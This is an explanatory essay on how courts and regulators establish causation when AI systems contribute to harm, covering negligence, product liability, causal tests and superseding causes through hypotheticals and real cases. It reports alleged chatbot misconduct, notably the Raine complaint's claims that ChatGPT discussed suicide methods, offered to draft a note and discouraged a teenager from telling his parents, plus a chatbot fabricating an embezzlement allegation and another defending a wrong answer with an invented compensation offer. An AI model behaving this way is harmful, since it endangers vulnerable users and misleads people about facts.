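# Proving That an AI System Contributed to Harm: Causation in Courts and Before Regulators

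## What does a court have to decide when it asks whether an AI system caused harm?

In law, causation is the link between one person's conduct and another person's injury. A court must find that link before it can order anyone to pay compensation. The link is often too obvious to dispute, as when a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Causation becomes the main dispute when several people and machines were involved between the conduct and the injury. Those machines now often include AI systems, which are software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. AI systems advise doctors, steer cars and answer customers, and some people who were harmed afterwards have sued.

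An AI system cannot be the defendant because, unlike a person or a company, it has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights, owe duties and be sued. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, starts from the premise that someone who wants redress must therefore find a person or company to hold accountable for the system. Defendants have occasionally argued otherwise. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) recounts how Air Canada, after its chatbot had promised a customer a discount, argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

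California has barred a related defense by statute. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) that defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The provision, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows them to present evidence on foreseeability, the fault of others and causation, so they can argue that the AI made no difference to the harm.

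The court has to decide whether someone's breach of duty or a defect in a product caused the harm. The AI's output is a link between that breach or defect and the harm, so examining the AI's role is only one step in the inquiry.

### What the claimant has to prove

Most injury claims are for negligence or product liability. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and that the breach caused her a foreseeable kind of harm. In product liability, she must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under strict product liability she need not show that anyone was careless, which is a large advantage if the law counts the AI system as a product.

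In England, strict liability currently covers AI only inside physical goods such as robots, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, which adds that the Law Commission intends to review whether pure software should count. Whittaker, a lawyer who advised the drafters, was summarising *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It was issued by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. The European Union's revised product liability directive of 2024 does cover software. In the United States, Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that some uses of AI suit negligence, others product liability, and others rules that a legislature would have to write.

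Whichever form the claim takes, causation has two parts. The defendant's breach or the product's defect must be a factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it (courts have other tests for cases where this one gives the wrong answer). It must also be a proximate cause, which English lawyers usually call a legal cause. This second requirement limits how far responsibility extends, and it depends mostly on whether the harm was among the foreseeable risks.

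The Law Commission illustrates foreseeability with a household robot that passes an enormous number of tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. Negligence law requires only that its makers could have foreseen a risk that covers the harm, even if they could not have foreseen the exact mechanism, and a machine that moves around a room with an infant in it plainly might hurt the infant. The makers would still not be negligent if they took every reasonable precaution, because they would have breached no duty. Lior similarly argues that when AI pursues goals its designers did not intend, the general danger is well known even though the particular failure is very hard to predict, so the result depends on how broadly the court describes the risk.

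The claimant has to prove that her case is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, calls the civil standard an all-or-nothing approach. A claimant can recover her whole loss if she shows that causation is just over 50% likely, but she recovers nothing if she falls just short. For certain kinds of uncertainty, some legal systems instead award damages in proportion to the likelihood that the defendant caused the loss.

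Lawyers who handle drug and chemical cases divide factual causation further, and the same division applies to AI. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a manual for American judges, distinguish general causation (can this agent cause this disease?) from specific causation (did it do so in this person?). The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025) has since replaced the edition containing their chapter, but the distinction is standard. Studies of large groups can show that heavy use of a chatbot raises the risk of self-harm, but they cannot by themselves show that it led a particular user to self-harm. AI cases can also have the opposite gap, when a full transcript of what the system told one person survives but nobody has studied what such systems do to people in general.

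### A death on a hospital ward

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a tool to help detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The tool reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record, estimates the patient's risk, and alerts ward staff when the estimate passes a level the hospital chose. The developer sent out an update some weeks ago.

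One evening, a woman admitted with an infection starts to get worse. One of her laboratory results is still pending, and the tool sends no alert. A nurse notices that the patient's pulse and breathing have sped up but, with a full ward and no alert on the screen, does not call a doctor. By the time a doctor sees her in the morning, antibiotics can no longer save her, and she dies. Her family sues the developer and the hospital, alleging that since the update the tool has treated missing laboratory results as normal.

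Against the developer, the family has to prove a series of links:

1. The tool did treat the missing result as normal that evening.
2. If it had handled the gap properly, it would have sent an alert, and early enough to matter.
3. The staff would have acted on the alert.
4. Treatment at that hour would have saved her.
5. Death from late treatment is among the risks that made the fault a wrong in the first place.

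The last is easy here, since the tool exists to catch sepsis early. The claim could fail on any of the others. In the case against the hospital, the family would instead argue that a competent nurse would have called the doctor because of what she saw, with or without an alert, and that the doctor would have come in time. Both claims can succeed, because one death can have several legal causes.

The usual chain in such cases runs from the developer, who makes the system, to the deployer, who puts it to use (here the hospital), to the user or professional who works with it (the nurse), to the victim. Real chains are often longer. In the Law Commission's example of a medical diagnostic system, one company trains a general-purpose model, a contractor adapts it to the task, a data firm helps prepare the extra training data and a software firm builds the program around it. The party closest to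 the patient may not have the most control over how the tool behaves. The hospital can switch the tool off at any time but may have had little say in its design. The data firm has no contact with patients, yet it may have shaped the tool's errors more than anyone else.

That leaves a family in some doubt about whom to sue. The Law Commission thinks it might be hard to show that a healthcare provider was negligent if it used the tool as intended and otherwise behaved reasonably. Under the Taskforce's statement, an English family could still sue the NHS trust. Whittaker reports that a trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, so it cannot escape liability by blaming a third party for a defect in the tool. The trust would then probably ask the developer to contribute to the damages, according to the law firm Shoosmiths in *New tech old law part 2*. The trust and the developer,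 which can both afford experts, would argue in that separate dispute about what the defect caused.

### Compared with what?

Several links in the sepsis case are claims about what would have happened. To test them, the court has to compare the actual events with an imagined course of events, the comparison case, and the answer can change completely depending on which comparison case it picks.

Suppose the evidence shows that before the tool arrived the ward had no routine screening for sepsis, and that staff usually missed patients like this one. Without any AI, she would still have died, so compared with that ward the tool made no difference. But if the same tool had handled missing results properly, the alert would have gone out, the doctor would have come and she would have lived, so the defect did make a difference. If the tool had kept the defect but the developer had warned the hospital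 that it was unreliable whenever a result was missing, her survival would have depended on whether the hospital passed the warning on and whether a nurse on a full ward remembered it.

The court must choose the comparison that matches the wrong the claimant alleges. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains this rule, which some scholars call "tortious-aspect causation". The careless aspect of the defendant's conduct must have led to the injury, so it is not enough that the defendant was careless and that the conduct as a whole led to it. If the family complains of the defect, the comparison is the tool without the defect. If they complain that the developer did not disclose the tool's limits, the comparison is the tool with a warning. If they complain that the developer tested the update too little, they must show that more testing would have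 found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the update back.

Showing that the patient would have fared no better with no AI at all can defeat causation in a claim that the hospital should never have installed the tool, but not in a claim about the tool's defect. Developers will be drawn to this comparison because a tool that catches some patients and misses others seems to leave nobody worse off. On the facts just given, the claim about installation would fail. People who work beside a dependable system tend to stop checking it, however, a habit that the Law Commission discusses as automation complacency. The claim could succeed on causation if the nurse took the blank screen as reassurance and would have called the doctor had there been no screen, because the patient might then have lived on a ward without the tool.

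### Why the proof is hard, and whether the difficulty is new

Four features of AI systems make such a case hard to prove. The first is opacity, for which the Law Commission identifies two sources. Companies keep the details of their systems secret, as the maker of a risk-scoring program called COMPAS did when a Wisconsin offender challenged its use in his sentencing. Even when every detail is disclosed, experts often cannot explain why a large model produced a given output. The second feature is that outputs vary. A small change in the input can produce a very different result, and many chatbots give different answers to the same question. Third, systems are updated, so the version in use today may not be the one in use when the harm occurred. Fourth, many parties shaped the result.

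There is disagreement about which of these matters most. In a 2022 impact assessment that Kim quotes at length, European Commission staff emphasized the technology. They argued that opacity can make it very hard or even impossible for victims to connect a harmful output to a human act, and that systems that keep adapting after release add to the difficulty. Kim thinks this misidentifies the problem. A model computes its output from its inputs by fixed mathematical steps, and people chose the data, the training method and the setting in which it runs. On this account, humans still have control, but it is spread across so many people that the main difficulty is working out whose act or omission was decisive, and courts have dealt with scattered causes before.

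Parts of Kim's argument are dated. It relies on the fact that most systems of the time served a single narrow task, which describes today's AI agents poorly. Kim also holds that the same input yields the same output if all relevant conditions are the same, but an outsider can seldom reproduce all the conditions of a commercial system that changes every few weeks. The claim about scattered human causes depends on neither point and seems right.

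Several later writers also doubt that opacity is a new kind of obstacle. Abraham and Sharkey point out that the usual legal standards concern how reasonable the defendant's conduct was, or how safe the design was, and a court can judge both without knowing how the AI reached its decision. Ramakrishnan compares the model with the human brain, which courts have never had to decode to decide a case about human error. He takes more seriously a narrower objection from Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, that a claimant harmed by such an opaque system may be unable to show that the developer's particular lapse, such as too little testing, led to the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness was strong. The law firm Freshfields reports in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that the Taskforce accepts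 that a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what would otherwise have happened, but doubts that the problem is peculiar to AI. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) was less comfortable in its comments on the statement, and wanted more on errors with no obvious human fault behind them, such as those that come from flawed training data.

In the sepsis case, the two difficulties affect different links in the causal chain. An expert can test whether a corrected version of the tool would have sent an alert by running the patient's record through it, provided that the record and the software survive. The expert doesn't need to understand the model's inner workings, because the alleged fault is one that somebody can describe and repair. If the tool had rated this patient as low risk for no reason that anyone could name, there would be no obvious corrected version to run.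 The family would have to propose a better design and show that it would have caught her sepsis. Opacity would make that harder to prove, so APIL's worry is well founded there. But full access to the model would not show whether the nurse would have acted on an alert or whether the hospital set the alert level sensibly, because those are questions about people.

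## Which tests decide whether the harm would have happened anyway?

Courts in England and the United States start from the but-for test, and most courts in continental Europe use some version of it. The claimant must show that she would have escaped the harm if the defendant had not breached his duty or the product had not been defective. This test settles most cases, but it works badly when several causes overlap or when nobody can establish what would have happened, so judges and scholars have developed other tests for those situations. Courts apply most of these only under narrow conditions, which AI claims may or may not meet.

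### The patient who would have died anyway

The textbook English case is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968). Three night watchmen arrived at a London casualty department vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine them and sent a message that they should go home and call their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning hours later. The judge found the doctor negligent. But he also found that Barnett would have died even with proper care, because the hospital could not have identified the poison and given an antidote in time. Barnett's widow therefore recovered nothing.

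The developer in the sepsis case could use the same argument. Suppose a corrected version of the tool would have sent an alert at 9 p.m. If antibiotics at 10 p.m. would probably have saved the patient, the defect made a difference. But if the infection was already beyond treatment by 9 p.m., the defect, however serious, did not cause her death.

A claim also fails if the harm came before the breach. In *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council*, a 2024 Supreme Court case summarised by Wiss-Carline (2026), a homeowner's property had lost value because Japanese knotweed spread from council land. He recovered no damages because the loss predated the council's breach, which ran from 2013 to 2018. Likewise, a developer whose only breach was a careless update is not liable for harm that the earlier version had already done.

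The nurse's part is harder to reconstruct, because she never received an alert and the court has to decide what she would have done with one. The House of Lords dealt with a similar question in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor negligently failed to attend a small child with breathing trouble, and testified that she would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come. The judges held that a court must first decide what she would have done and then, if she would not have inserted the tube, whether that would have been negligent. A hospital therefore cannot defend itself by proving that its staff would have made a second negligent mistake. The developer is better placed because it is not legally responsible for the nurse's conduct. If the hospital's logs show that staff routinely dismissed the tool's alerts, the developer can argue that one more alert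 would have changed nothing.

A chain of events can be improbable even when each link is probable. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the corrected tool would have sent the alert in time, a 70% chance that staff would then have acted on it, and a 70% chance that the treatment would then have worked. The chance that the patient would have lived is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A judge who asks only whether the patient would probably have lived would reject the claim, but a judge who considers each link separately and treats it as settled once it passes 50% would allow it. English judges often take the second approach to past facts, and scholars of evidence have long argued about whether they should.

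### An answer that nobody believed

A false statement usually does harm because someone believes it, but nobody believed the one in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. The output included an invented allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl doubted the allegation, established within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it.

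Walters sued for defamation in a Georgia trial court, which ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, on several separate grounds. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen warnings that the output could be wrong, would not have taken it as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it had the greater degree of fault that a public figure must prove. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual loss, and the judge held that the evidence rebutted any presumption of damage. She made no separate finding on but-for causation, but her ruling on damages implies that Walters's reputation would have been the same without the false output.

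The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled on causation in a case that became public in January 2026. A user named Liang had asked a chatbot about a university campus and received a wrong answer. When Liang objected, the chatbot generated text defending the answer and offering 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the offer did not bind the company, that liability depended on fault, and that the company had taken reasonable care. It also found that Liang had not proved any actual loss, and that there was no causal link because the wrong information had not materially affected Liang's decisions.

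Both claimants would have had a stronger case on causation if someone had acted on the answer before learning it was false, for instance if a station had cancelled Walters's show or an applicant had missed a deadline. The evidence would come from people's messages and decisions, and access to the model would add little. Belief matters less when the complaint is about encouragement or instructions, which can influence a person who has not been misled about any fact.

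### Two causes, each enough by itself

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire the railway had started merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, the railway could argue that its fire made no difference. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected that argument and held the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. American courts came to call this the substantial-factor test, and many extended it well beyond merging fires.

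California still uses the substantial-factor test. Under the state's standard jury instruction, CACI 430, jurors consider whether a reasonable person would think the conduct contributed to the harm. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges omit that sentence when independent causes were each sufficient to cause the harm. In ordinary California cases, the substantial-factor test therefore usually includes the but-for test.

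The wording of the test could matter in claims about chatbots and self-harm. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, a pending California case in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to Mr Raine's suicide by encouraging suicidal thoughts, giving information about methods, and dissuading him from telling his parents. OpenAI responds that the chatbot advised him more than a hundred times to contact crisis resources. A juror might believe that he would have lived without the chatbot but still consider its part too small, compared with a long period of distress, to be substantial. If the judge omitted the optional sentence, another juror might find that the chatbot contributed without asking whether he would have died anyway. The jury in K.G.M., a 2026 California trial over the design of social media apps, also had to apply this test.

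This kind of confusion led the American Law Institute to drop the phrase "substantial factor", which its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* had used as a test. The Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarize American common law, and state courts often follow them. Section 26 of the *Restatement (Third)* volume on physical and emotional harm (2010) makes conduct a factual cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Section 27 adds an exception for cases like the merging fires. If several acts occurred, and each would have been a but-for cause at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause.

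The drafters explained that the older phrase had a proper use only for overlapping causes. Elsewhere, they said, it misled people by suggesting either that something less than a but-for cause was enough or that a true but-for cause might be too minor to count. It also mixed the factual question with a judgment about how far responsibility should extend, which belongs to proximate cause. The highest court in Massachusetts accepted most of this reasoning in *Doull v. Foster* (2021) and returned to the but-for test in ordinary negligence cases.

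Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, proposed a more general solution in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), developing earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, a condition was a cause of a harm if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm.

Consider an employer that sends every application to two AI filters from different vendors and rejects anyone who gets a low score from either. An applicant has a gap in her work history because of cancer treatment. Both filters wrongly score her as unreliable, and the employer rejects her. Vendor A observes that filter B would have ended her application anyway, and vendor B says the same of filter A. Both are right, so neither filter is a but-for cause, even though she would have gone through to an interview if both had worked. The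 NESS test handles the case as follows:

1. The relevant actual conditions are her application, the employer's rule, the low score from A and the low score from B.
2. Her application, the rule and A's score were together sufficient for the rejection. B's score does not need to be in the set.
3. Without A's score, the other two conditions in that set would not have been sufficient. A's score was therefore a necessary element of the set, and so a cause.
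4. The same steps with B's score in place of A's make B's score a cause too.

Section 27 of the *Restatement* gives the same result. The outcome changes if the employer runs the filters in sequence and discards her application after A's score, before filter B processes it. B's score is then hypothetical, and only actual conditions count, so A's error is the only one of the two that is a cause. Under the but-for test, vendor A's error would still not count as a cause.

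The NESS test does not decide how much money she should get. Suppose filter B had correctly rejected her because she lacked a license that the job required. A's error would still be a cause under NESS, but she could not have gotten the job anyway, so a court would have good reason to award her little or nothing.

Applying the test also requires knowing which conditions were sufficient for which outcomes. This is easy when one low score is enough under an employer's rule, but much harder when a model combines hundreds of inputs. Some philosophers also object that nobody can identify a causally sufficient set of conditions without already knowing what causes what. Computer scientists have tried to answer such objections with formal definitions of actual cause.

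### Small contributions to one harm

English courts have not adopted the NESS test as a general rule. They use the material contribution test, which comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords. Wardlaw, a foundry worker, developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources. Murray and Crawford explain in *Material contribution in fact* that his employer was in breach of duty over the dust from the swing grinders but not over the dust from the pneumatic hammers. The employer argued that Wardlaw had to rule out the innocent dust as the cause. The judges held that he needed to prove only that the wrongful dust had contributed materially to his disease. Lord Reid considered a contribution material unless it was trivial enough for the law to ignore.

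Wardlaw's disease gets worse as the dose of dust increases, so we can at least imagine how much of it the grinders caused. Other diseases are indivisible, meaning that their severity does not depend on the dose. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a worker blamed his Parkinson's disease on exposure to an industrial solvent. According to the law reporter ICLR, the trial judge held the company liable for all the consequences of the disease. The Court of Appeal accepted that material contribution can apply to an indivisible disease, but allowed the company's appeal because the evidence did not show that the solvent had contributed to the worker's Parkinson's.

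A claimant cannot choose material contribution simply because it is easier. In a 2025 case that LexisNexis summarizes, the Court of Appeal said that judges should first try to decide using the but-for test, even when an injury plainly had many causes. They may turn to material contribution only if they cannot decide for either side on that test.

Material contribution was one of the main additions to the final version of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms, which Freshfields dates to 7 July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final text covers cases in which several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why the doctrine should not extend to AI. The statement does not bind any court, but it may carry weight because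 English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* recounts.

*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one with only human staff and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they take the pollution above a threshold. As described, the example does not really need the doctrine. If one discharge alone would have stayed below the threshold, each was necessary and passes the but-for test. If one alone would have crossed it, each was sufficient, as with the merging fires.

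The situation that Mishcon de Reya describe requires at least three equal contributors. Suppose a bank freezes an account when its risk score reaches 70, and three vendors' AI systems each wrongly add 40 points to a customer's score. One error alone would not trigger the freeze, but any two would, because together they add 80 points. No single error was necessary or sufficient for the freeze, yet the account would have stayed open if none of the errors had occurred. Material contribution would help the customer here. Each error is also a cause under the NESS test, because it was a necessary part of a sufficient set containing just one other error.

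The Taskforce relies on a recent Supreme Court endorsement of the doctrine as a general principle. Mishcon de Reya do not name the decision, but a likely candidate is the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a test case on whether insurance policies covered business losses from the Covid-19 pandemic. In an example from the leading judgment, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it is natural to call each of them a cause. The court was interpreting insurance contracts, so a claimant who cited the case against a negligent developer would be asking for it to be extended.

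The scope of the Taskforce's version is also somewhat uncertain. Mandagere reads it as limited to cases with several wrongdoers whose combined conduct was necessary for the harm. Wardlaw's case involved only one wrongdoer, and the other source of dust was innocent. AI claims will often be similar, with a careless error at one company and a blameless one at another, and on Mandagere's reading the Taskforce's version offers these claimants less than *Bonnington* does.

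### Contributions to risk, and lost chances

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos fibers under several employers and developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Each employer had been careless, but no one could show scientifically whose fibers had started the disease, so every claim would have failed on the ordinary test. The House of Lords held that a worker needed to show only that an employer's breach had materially increased his risk. This was a bigger concession to claimants than *Bonnington*, where Wardlaw still had to prove that the wrongful dust had contributed to his illness.

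Judges have kept the exception narrow because it is so generous. It applies only when current science makes it impossible to prove causation in the ordinary way and the competing sources of risk worked in the same or much the same way. *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) shows what usually happens outside those limits. A premature baby went blind after doctors negligently gave him too much oxygen, but his prematurity had exposed him to several other conditions that could also cause blindness. The House of Lords held that adding excess oxygen to the list of possible causes did not prove that it had caused the blindness.

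The High Court was similarly strict in 2026, when it rejected claims over Covid-19 infections in care homes. The judgment, The National Archives' *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State for Health*, describes the dilemma of claimants exposed to a disease many times, sometimes innocently and sometimes through a defendant's fault. The claimants here tried to present an increased risk of infection as a contribution to the mechanism of injury. According to CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, the judge replied that the mechanism was the infection itself, and that they could not link it to virus particles for which a defendant was to blame. The judge feared that a looser approach would bring *Fairchild* into ordinary disease claims without the controls that limit its use.

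The Taskforce nevertheless suggests that *Fairchild* could help in AI cases. Mandagere quotes the Taskforce's view that the scientific impossibility of establishing the right comparison "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the courts have not used the *Fairchild* exception outside personal injury, though some lawyers argue that they should.

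AI claimants would have trouble meeting the *Fairchild* conditions. Suppose a man takes a dangerous dose of a medicine after three chatbots gave him careless advice, and no record shows which answer he followed. The difficulty there is the missing record, not a limit of scientific knowledge. If instead the only dispute is why one model produced one output, there may be no competing wrongdoers, and the alternative explanation may be that a careful developer's model would have produced the same output. That is closer to *Wilsher* than to *Fairchild*. The best candidate is a case in which several developers were careless in the same way and the harm certainly came from one of their systems.

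Some claimants try to avoid the problem by redefining the injury as the loss of a chance. English law generally refuses this for physical injury. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's injured hip. There was a 75% chance that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of his damages, but the House of Lords overturned that award. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis cut a man's chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%, and he also lost, by three votes to two.

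On this approach, the sepsis patient's family would recover nothing in England if prompt treatment had offered her only a 40% chance of survival. Some American states would allow damages in proportion to the lost chance. Massachusetts did so in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008) for a patient whose doctor had deprived him of a 37.5% chance of survival.

English courts are more willing to value a lost chance when the loss is financial and depends on what someone else would have decided. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an actress reached the last fifty of a contest with twelve prizes, but missed the final selection because the organizer did not give her proper notice. She recovered £100 for the lost chance. *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995) sets out the modern rule. The claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities what she herself would have done, but need only show a real or substantial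 chance that the other person would have acted in her favor. If a recruitment agency had agreed to forward an application and its AI filter discarded it by mistake, the applicant would have to prove that she would have gone to the interview, but not that she would have got the job. The court would then value her chance of getting it.

### Can anyone know what an opaque system would have done?

Almost all of these tests rely on a comparison case at some point, and critics of the existing law argue that opaque AI may not allow one. Bathaee warned in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that American doctrines of intent and causation developed around human conduct and might not work for machine-learning systems. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the problem, both of which the Taskforce recognizes. The evidence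 needed to work out the comparison case may be missing, or working it out may be conceptually impossible.

The Taskforce, which doubts that the problem is peculiar to AI, treats opacity as a difficulty of evidence and sees no reason of principle to abandon the but-for test. It adds that in many cases the system's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). Where it does, courts can draw inferences from the evidence that survives, and can take a more generous view of the claimant's evidence if the defendant should have kept a record and did not. Experts can also experiment. A&O Shearman mention simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, which are the restrictions that developers place on a model's output. (The Taskforce discusses misuse by third parties separately, as a matter of legal causation.)

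A court can apply the balance of probabilities even when a chatbot's answers vary, because experiments can estimate how often it would give a harmful one. Suppose a developer negligently left out a guardrail, and an expert restores it and runs the same conversation a thousand times. If the harmful answer appears in only 200 of the runs, the guardrail would probably have prevented it.

The Taskforce's reply is weaker when the alleged fault lies in the training. A developer that had chosen its data more carefully could have produced any of many different models, some of which would have made the same mistake. Building even one of them for an expert to test may cost far more than the claim is worth. Courts make comparable judgments in medicine, where nobody can rerun a patient's illness, but they can usually draw on studies of many similar patients. There may be no such studies of a model that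 was in service for six weeks.

Claimants also have to pay for the evidence before a judge can take a flexible view of it. *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' response to the Taskforce's draft statement, quotes the Taskforce as saying that the law "may well" approach causation differently where evidence is difficult, but that this "remains to be seen". The association argued that a law firm would take a very large risk on such a case, and that many injured people would struggle to find a lawyer. The final statement added material contribution to the available arguments, but firms still could not tell from it which arguments a court would accept.

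## When does a human choice cut the link between the AI's output and the harm?

A chatbot's answer or a risk score usually causes physical harm only after somebody acts on it. That person may be a nurse who trusts a screen showing no alert, a teenager in distress or a man planning to kill. Even if the claimant proves that the harm would not have happened without the AI, the defendant can argue that the later human act was a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. This argument concerns proximate cause and is central to the lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots.

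### The risks that made the conduct wrongful

Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. One example is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. If she drops it and it breaks her toe, he is not liable. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, and the broken toe did not result from that risk.

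Section 34 applies the same limit when another person's act, or a force of nature, also helped to cause the harm. The main question is whether the danger of such an act was one of the reasons to take care. Older cases put more weight on whether the later act was deliberate or criminal. English judges reason similarly to section 34. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out for wallpaper and left his client's house unlocked, and a thief stole her jewelry. The court held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

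In the sepsis case, the nurse's failure to call a doctor, even if negligent, would probably not break the causal link between the developer's tool and the harm, because hospitals buy such tools partly to catch what busy staff overlook. The developer would have a much better argument that the link was broken if someone on the ward had switched the tool off to harm the patient.

Under California's standard jury instruction on superseding causes, CACI 432, the defendant must prove that the later conduct was highly unusual, that he had no reason to expect it, and that it led to a different kind of harm from the one his own conduct threatened. If the later conduct was a crime, a separate instruction applies, and the jury decides whether the defendant could have foreseen that someone would take advantage of the situation to commit that type of act.

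The Taskforce treats misuse by third parties as a question of legal causation, so the ordinary English rule applies. A stranger's deliberate wrongdoing usually breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant had a duty to guard against that kind of wrongdoing. If a fraudster tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing a customer's details and empties her account, the bank cannot argue that the theft broke the chain, because it had a duty to protect those details from thieves. If the fraudster instead used a general writing assistant to correct the spelling in a letter to his victim, the assistant's developer could fairly argue that he alone was responsible for the crime. Most real disputes will fall between these two cases.

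### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation. The leading California case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a family alleged that the defendants had driven a man to suicide by threatening and humiliating him. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant who intends to cause serious mental distress is liable if the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide, even if the victim was sane. A negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse, and the suicide is a superseding cause if the victim understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself.

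The rule is different for people whose job is to prevent suicide. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against a hospital over the death of a psychiatric patient who had already attempted suicide. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), it held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. A chatbot that discusses a user's despair for months resembles both the hospital and the pastors in some respects, and the parties will disagree about which it resembles more.

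In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their 19-year-old son killed himself while listening to Osbourne's songs. The court ruled against them, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because the death was not foreseeable. It noted that Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and had not interacted with any particular listener. Chatbot companies cannot make that argument, because their systems reply to one person about what he has just written.

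English law is more favourable to families when the defendant's breach caused the mental illness. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after an accident at work and killed himself almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death. His depression had impaired his judgment, so the judges did not regard the suicide as a fully voluntary choice that broke the chain of causation. A family suing over a chatbot in England would still have to prove that a breach by the company caused or worsened the illness.

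### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a Californian, was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents' complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by late fall was confiding in it about anxiety and loneliness. In December he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming. The parents allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him from January and later offered to draft a suicide note. They blame design choices in GPT-4o, the model he used, including its memory for personal details, humanlike manner and tendency to agree with users. They say these features made him dependent on the chatbot and drew him away from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but did not stop the conversations.

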